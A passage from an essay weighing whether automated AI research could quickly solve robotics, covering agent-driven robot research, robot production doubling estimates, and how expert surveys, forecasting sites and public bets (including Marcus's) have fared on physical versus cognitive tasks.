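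By 2026 agents were doing more of the work. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, using four processors at once, and had to deal with simulator startup faults as well as research questions. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes and revises the program that decides where a humanoid should stand and reach. A separate low-level controller carries out the movements, so *HuGo* is again mostly evidence about planning.

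*SimEX* (2026), a project at Amazon, moves the agent's research into simulation, where it can improve a robot program by trial and error instead of writing it in a single pass. *SEAR* (2026) provides common tools for running such agents both in simulation and on real robots, and lists seven similar systems released since mid-September 2026. With so many groups at work, much better tests of the third premise should appear within a year or two.

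A company with many robots can run physical trials quickly. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. At five minutes per trial, this takes 25 hours with one robot and 15 minutes with 100. Testing for wear is harder to speed up. Inference Magazine gives the example of a touch-sensitive material that has to survive a month of intense use, and a simulation can predict only imperfectly whether it will.

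### Who builds the robots?

*RoboBuilder* (2026) shows how far automated research had come by November 2026. Four coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, designed every robot in the study and proposed corrections to the simulator, but people built and tested all the physical robots and judged the results from video.

New kinds of hardware will probably need even more physical work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds projects on touch-sensitive skin, artificial muscles and joints that need fewer gearboxes. AI could suggest designs for all of these, but someone still has to build and test each prototype.

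Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how quickly robots could multiply once they build one another. A robot that works day and night, as efficiently as the best workers, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories take a year or two to build, so Forethought estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. The estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, which the first three premises are supposed to establish.

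Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings, or ten years at that pace. If growth sped up with experience as it has in the economy as a whole, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings, the increase would take a little over five years. Converting car factories to make robots could skip many of the early doublings. Aschenbrenner's "few years" is possible, but probably only if existing factories can be converted quickly.

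### What would count, and by when?

In Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho accept that automated research might make AI much better very quickly, but they criticize forecasters for rarely asking how hard a particular technology is to build. They propose defining the technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources the AI would need to build it. They found only one public example of this approach, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

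For robots, the technology could be one that completes 90% of a fixed list of household chores in homes it has never seen, without remote help. The assumption about AI could be Aschenbrenner's milestone of automating more than 90% of AI research. These are possible tests of each premise:

| Premise | Evidence in 2026 | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
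| AI can automate research | Heavy use by developers; small gains in METR's test | By the end of 2027, agents improve highly optimised code more cheaply than people | People still make most of the hard improvements at the end of 2028 |
| Algorithms are the limit | Pretraining reduces the recordings needed; some hands are too weak or too wide | By the end of 2028, agents double a robot's success in new homes without new recordings or hardware | Success rises only after companies add recordings or better hands |
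| Tests can be simulated or fast | Models write good rewards and control code in simulation | By the end of 2028, most gains in simulation carry over to real robots | Most gains disappear on real robots |
| Companies can build the robots | Agents design robots; people build them | Output of capable robots at least doubles every year to 2030 | Output stalls although the robots work and buyers want them |

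If AI reaches the research milestone by the end of 2028 and "a few years" means up to four, the household robot should exist by the end of 2032. If AI reaches the milestone but the robot doesn't exist by then, the claim that automated research would solve robotics fails. If AI misses the milestone, Aschenbrenner's dates are wrong, but that claim remains untested.

Others put the deadline much later. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He bases this partly on his reporting about self-driving cars and pavement robots, which took longer than people expected.

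Project Fetch is an earlier, much smaller test. Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. Claude still could not program the robot dog to bring back the beach ball, but a researcher with more robotics experience could, so the dog's hardware was not the obstacle. If a later general model can program the dog to do this within minutes, reliably and without special robot training, that would be modest evidence for the first two premises. It would provide little evidence about delicate manual work, because the dog only has to nudge a ball.

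## How did surveys, markets and bets on lagging domains fare?

Surveys, forecasting sites and bets are easier to score than company promises and sceptics' warnings, which seldom include a probability. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about specific tasks since its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and a few sceptics have offered bets with exact terms. So far, experts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics and overestimated it in handling objects, although few of the forecasts about physical tasks have reached their target dates.

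### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in October 2023 about when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task, and each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

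By this measure, respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Three of the 33 require a robot body: folding laundry, building any LEGO set from its instructions, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Most of the six tasks with later dates were intellectual.

| Task | Needs a body? | Date with a 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
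| Build a website that handles payments | No | By 2028 | Very likely feasible |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Yes | By 2033 | A robot has run at the necessary pace |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Yes | By 2033 | Not shown; robots are too slow |
| Build any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Yes | By 2033 | Not shown |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Yes | 2040 | Not shown |
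| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | No | 2042 | Disputed |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | No | 2045 | The date looks much too late |

The five-kilometre race is the clearest success among the physical tasks. Honor's robot Lightning averaged just under 12 minutes per five kilometres in the Beijing half-marathon of April 2026, while the human road record at the time of the survey was 12 minutes 49 seconds. Nobody has staged the exact race in the question, but the robot held that pace for four times the distance.

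The laundry forecast is harder to judge. In early 2026 robots still folded far more slowly than people, so they failed on speed even when they folded well. But the survey asked what a leading laboratory could achieve with a year's effort. No laboratory has made that effort, so its result is unknown.

Earlier respondents had been more optimistic about robots. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts that small groups of researchers made before 2020. The median respondent gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry within five years, a 50% chance of assembling IKEA furniture and a 30% chance of assembling LEGO, but gave AI only a 15% chance of composing a song good enough for the American Top 40. The five years had passed by the end of 2024, and robots could do none of the three physical tasks to the required standard.

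Three misses do not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. If the tasks were independent, those probabilities would imply about an 18% chance of missing all three, and the true chance is higher because poor robotic manipulation would hold back all of them. The groups were also small (17 people for laundry), and individual answers on laundry ranged from 0% to 100%. The ten-year forecasts will be a stricter test, because the medians were 80% for laundry and 90% for furniture. Those deadlines arrive by 2029 at the latest.

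### Were researchers too slow or too fast?

The 2016 forecasts as a whole were about right on timing at first. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected nine of their short-term milestones to arrive by March 2023, and judged that ten had. Moving every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the set less accurate.

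Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the researchers were only slightly better than that at telling which milestones would come first. Levermore warns that some of the judgements were subjective.

A missed forecast date does not necessarily mean that a task was hard. *atari early*, an early check on the 2016 forecasts, found that AI had reached an Atari milestone ahead of schedule but had not yet mastered Angry Birds, which researchers had expected sooner. Neither game requires a body, and far fewer laboratories worked on Angry Birds, so research effort may explain the difference better than difficulty does.

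Predicted dates can move later between surveys even if researchers have not become more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later surveys and found that the predicted date had moved later for 15 of them. However, they kept tasks that AI could arguably already do, and their method can only give a date after the survey. A task that researchers in 2016 had expected by 2021 therefore had to get a later date in 2023, even if AI had achieved it on time.

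### Every task or every job?

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation. The answers should be similar, because occupations consist of tasks. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098 in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

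Grace and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that respondents may have been thinking of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. If that explained the whole 56-year gap, respondents would expect physical work to lag by that long. This is unlikely, because when the 2023 survey asked them to name one of the last occupations AI would automate, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. None of the five most common categories was a manual trade.

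The forecasts also depended heavily on the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave a probability for several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for several fixed probabilities. The first group expected to wait 34 years for AI that could do every task, and the second expected to wait 17. A change of wording can double the forecast, which is reason enough not to treat 56 years as a measured lag.

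### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives results from its first large tournament, held in 2022. The superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and the experts by 2046. Forecasts of such distant events could not be scored in the normal way, so the institute rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This method encourages careful thought, but it can reward forecasters for a shared mistake.

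Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and the experts gave it about 9%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced such scores in July 2025.

This was a large error in a domain where AI was already improving quickly, but it doesn't imply that the same people would underestimate progress in robotics. The laundry forecasts erred in the other direction. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, make measurable predictions that it scores over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable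 to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is too broad to show whether experts expected AI's motor skills to progress differently from its mathematical ability.

### Two dates on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events without staking money, has two questions that come closer to doing so. One asks when a "weakly general" AI will pass a set of tests that need only a computer, including school examinations, a short conversation test and a video game. The other sets stricter conditions, including that a robot assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The gap between the two median forecast dates is a rough measure of how far forecasters expect robots to lag.

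The gap between the two milestones shrank from about five years in August 2025 to about four in July 2026 because the forecast date for the weaker one moved later, while the date for the stricter one hardly changed. The smaller gap therefore doesn't suggest that forecasters had become more confident about robots.

Oddly, the weaker date moved later in a year when models improved so much. Forecasters may have decided that the exact terms would be hard to satisfy for reasons unrelated to ability, for example because someone has to organise the required conversation test.

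Besides the robot, the stricter question requires a longer and harder conversation test and higher scores in programming and expert knowledge, so some of the four years may be due to those requirements. The robot might equally be ready before the other requirements are met. Four years is a better estimate of the lag than the 56 from the AI Impacts survey, but it still compares two different sets of tests.

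### A capability forecast that came due

The general-factor method can be tested with a forecast that Pimpale and colleagues made in February 2025 from models' Elo ratings. They predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 87% with a strong harness and 54% with a simple one.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last milestone on the test before that deadline. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the method's typical error of ten points on past results. Because Anthropic used its own harness, the score provides little evidence about the 54% forecast.

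Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast left out large increases in the computing power models use while answering, which could raise scores. Reasoning models did use much more computing power, but scores still came in slightly below the forecast.

They also predicted 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks in which human experts score 1. Developers often report results for different subsets of tasks or with different numbers of attempts, so it is difficult to compare them fairly with the forecasts.

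The software result supports using general capability scores to forecast progress, but only in a domain where models already had middling scores and developers were competing hard. Even there, the 95% range for when models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027, and the range for 90% on Cybench covered three years. The range would be much wider for a robot benchmark with scores near zero.

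### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated the bottleneck view in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. He said a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a car with millions of hours of simulated practice still could not drive properly. He thought the difference was that the teenager has a model of how the world works, which people acquire as babies, mainly by watching.

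LeCun also explained why the success of language models might not carry over to video. A program that predicts a missing word can score each of perhaps 100,000 words. A video clip has endless plausible continuations, and he said nobody knew how to represent them properly.

LeCun's example for text was that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that even a vastly more powerful model trained on text would therefore never learn it.

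LeCun was soon proved wrong. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such situations a year later. GPT-3.5, which worked only with text, could usually answer the question too, so success did not depend on GPT-4's being built to handle images as well. The models had learned from text what LeCun thought text did not contain, perhaps by combining descriptions of trays, trains and spilled drinks. Under the scoring rule used here, this case counts in favor of the general-factor view, because models succeeded without the input he had named.

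LeCun's wider claim has done much better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records that in 2024 he was still asking why AI could not learn to drive in 20 hours, or to clear a table and fill a dishwasher after being shown once. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but they took more than a decade to develop. Most of Physical Intelligence's chores needed hours of new recordings. LeCun set no deadline for either skill, so the claim can't be scored on timing. The contrast suggests that knowing what will happen to an object is much easier for AI than learning to handle one.

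### Marcus's challenges and other bets

The psychologist Gary Marcus has tried harder than most sceptics to set precise terms for a bet. In June 2022, after Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus publicised a five-task challenge in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). Four tasks were cognitive: following a film, understanding a novel, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the five by the end of 2029, so he could lose even without any progress in robotics.

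Forecasters expected Marcus to lose. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. The figures were 99% for answering questions about a novel and 90% for converting proofs. The challenge is still open as of December 2026, and AI seems least likely to achieve the kitchen task.

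Marcus was right about a shorter deadline. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and another entrepreneur offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The date passed without such a system on any ordinary reading of "smarter", since even GPT-5 had no lasting memory. But the word is so vague that the result is weak evidence about any one domain.

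Some sceptics have offered bets with more precise physical terms. One condition in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* is that a robot must empty an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet, without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. An observer could check this with a stopwatch, but robots are still far too slow to meet it. The offer also includes a cognitive condition, that an AI score above 80% in every MMLU subject, and a driving condition, that Tesla's cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

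Marcus's best-known bet excludes physical work. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They excluded tasks such as cooking because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A win for Brundage would therefore not be evidence that robots were catching up.

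Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. AI can fail no more than two tasks, so it has to succeed at at least one of these. This probably explains why the Metaculus forecasters who expected Marcus to lose his 2022 challenge gave him an 83% chance of winning this bet.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet for money, he should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. But both men promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, and the winner gets only the right to choose where the loser's money goes. Brundage describes the odds as a sign of strong confidence, but he is risking less than they suggest.

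The bet was still open in December 2026. AI may already do some of the ten tasks. One of the ten is to master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are encouraging for Brundage, though commercial games are faster and more complicated. The judges may take months to decide after the deadline. They may also accept a system that took up to $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work to prepare for a task. AI could therefore win with help designed for each domain, so the result might show who was right about the date but not which view explains the cause.
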